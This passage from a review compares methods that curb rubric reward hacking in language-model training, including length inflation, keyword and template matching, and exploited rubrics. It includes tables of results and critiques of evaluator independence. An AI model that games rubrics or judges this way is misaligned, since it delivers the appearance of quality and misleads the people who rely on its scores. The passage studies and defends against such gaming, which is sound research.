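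| Step by step, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 / 33.9 / 34.4 | 11.8 / 13.8 / 19.4 | 40.3 / 37.4 |
| Plans first, Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9 / 33.6 / 33.9 | 38.2 / 34.5 / 52.4 | 38.4 / 37.3 |
| Plans first, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 / 35.9 / 35.9 | 36.1 / 30.8 / 66.2 | 39.6 / 38.9 |

SCORE improved the overall score in all four settings, but in three of them it beat DPO by only about half a point or less. Its clearest advantage was in valid citations, which fits the earlier argument that a judge needs access to sources. However, the citation check accepted claims that their sources only partly supported.

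Readability fell in all four settings, while comprehensiveness rose by 6 to 9 points. Zhu, Cai and colleagues attribute this to denser analysis and more citations. Padding would produce the same pattern, and they don't give the reports' lengths. Clarity scores on a second test, DeepResearch Eval, rose in all four settings, which is evidence against the reports simply being padded.

GPT-5.2, which had guided the training, also graded both tests. Zhu, Cai and colleagues report no human ratings. A judge model from another company and human readers for a sample of the reports would be a more independent check, especially since the readability and clarity scores moved in opposite directions.

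### Comparing the methods

The effects in the table below are on different scales, so you can't use them to rank the methods. The table also shows that few of the methods have been tested on research reports.

| Method | What changes | Behaviour it targets | System tested | Measured effect | Was the evaluation independent of the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved cap, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Maximum length | Length inflation | Medical answers | 42% shorter, hardly better | Partly, with criteria kept out of training |
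| *Rubric Dropout* | Criteria that count at each step | Templates and keyword matching | Medical and science answers | Up to 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science for the largest model | Mostly, with another judge and new questions, but still against rubrics |
| *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin and colleagues | Nothing; tests generated rubrics | Unsupported claims | Attacks on rubrics, without training | 8% to 26% of rubrics exploited | Yes, but the rate depends on the checking model |
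| RubricArmor, Yang and colleagues | Rubric, before training | Omitted or vague criteria | Chat answers | 0.7 to 6.2 points over original rubrics, corrected for length | Partly, with new questions but a language-model judge |
| Preference-learned rubrics | Model that writes the rubric | Rubrics that differ from readers' preferences | Research reports | Stronger training signal, according to the paper | Unclear; the paper calls its evaluation partly subjective |
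| SCORE, Zhu, Cai and colleagues | Rubric and evaluator, during training | Saturated rewards | Research agents | 2.5 to 5.0 points overall | No, GPT-5.2 also steered training |

Developers could combine some of these methods, for example by repairing a rubric before training and applying dropout during it. But 50% dropout would also remove the repaired criteria half the time, including a penalty for an invented figure. *Rubric Dropout* suggests giving each criterion its own dropout rate, set to zero for criteria that must always count, but does not test this.
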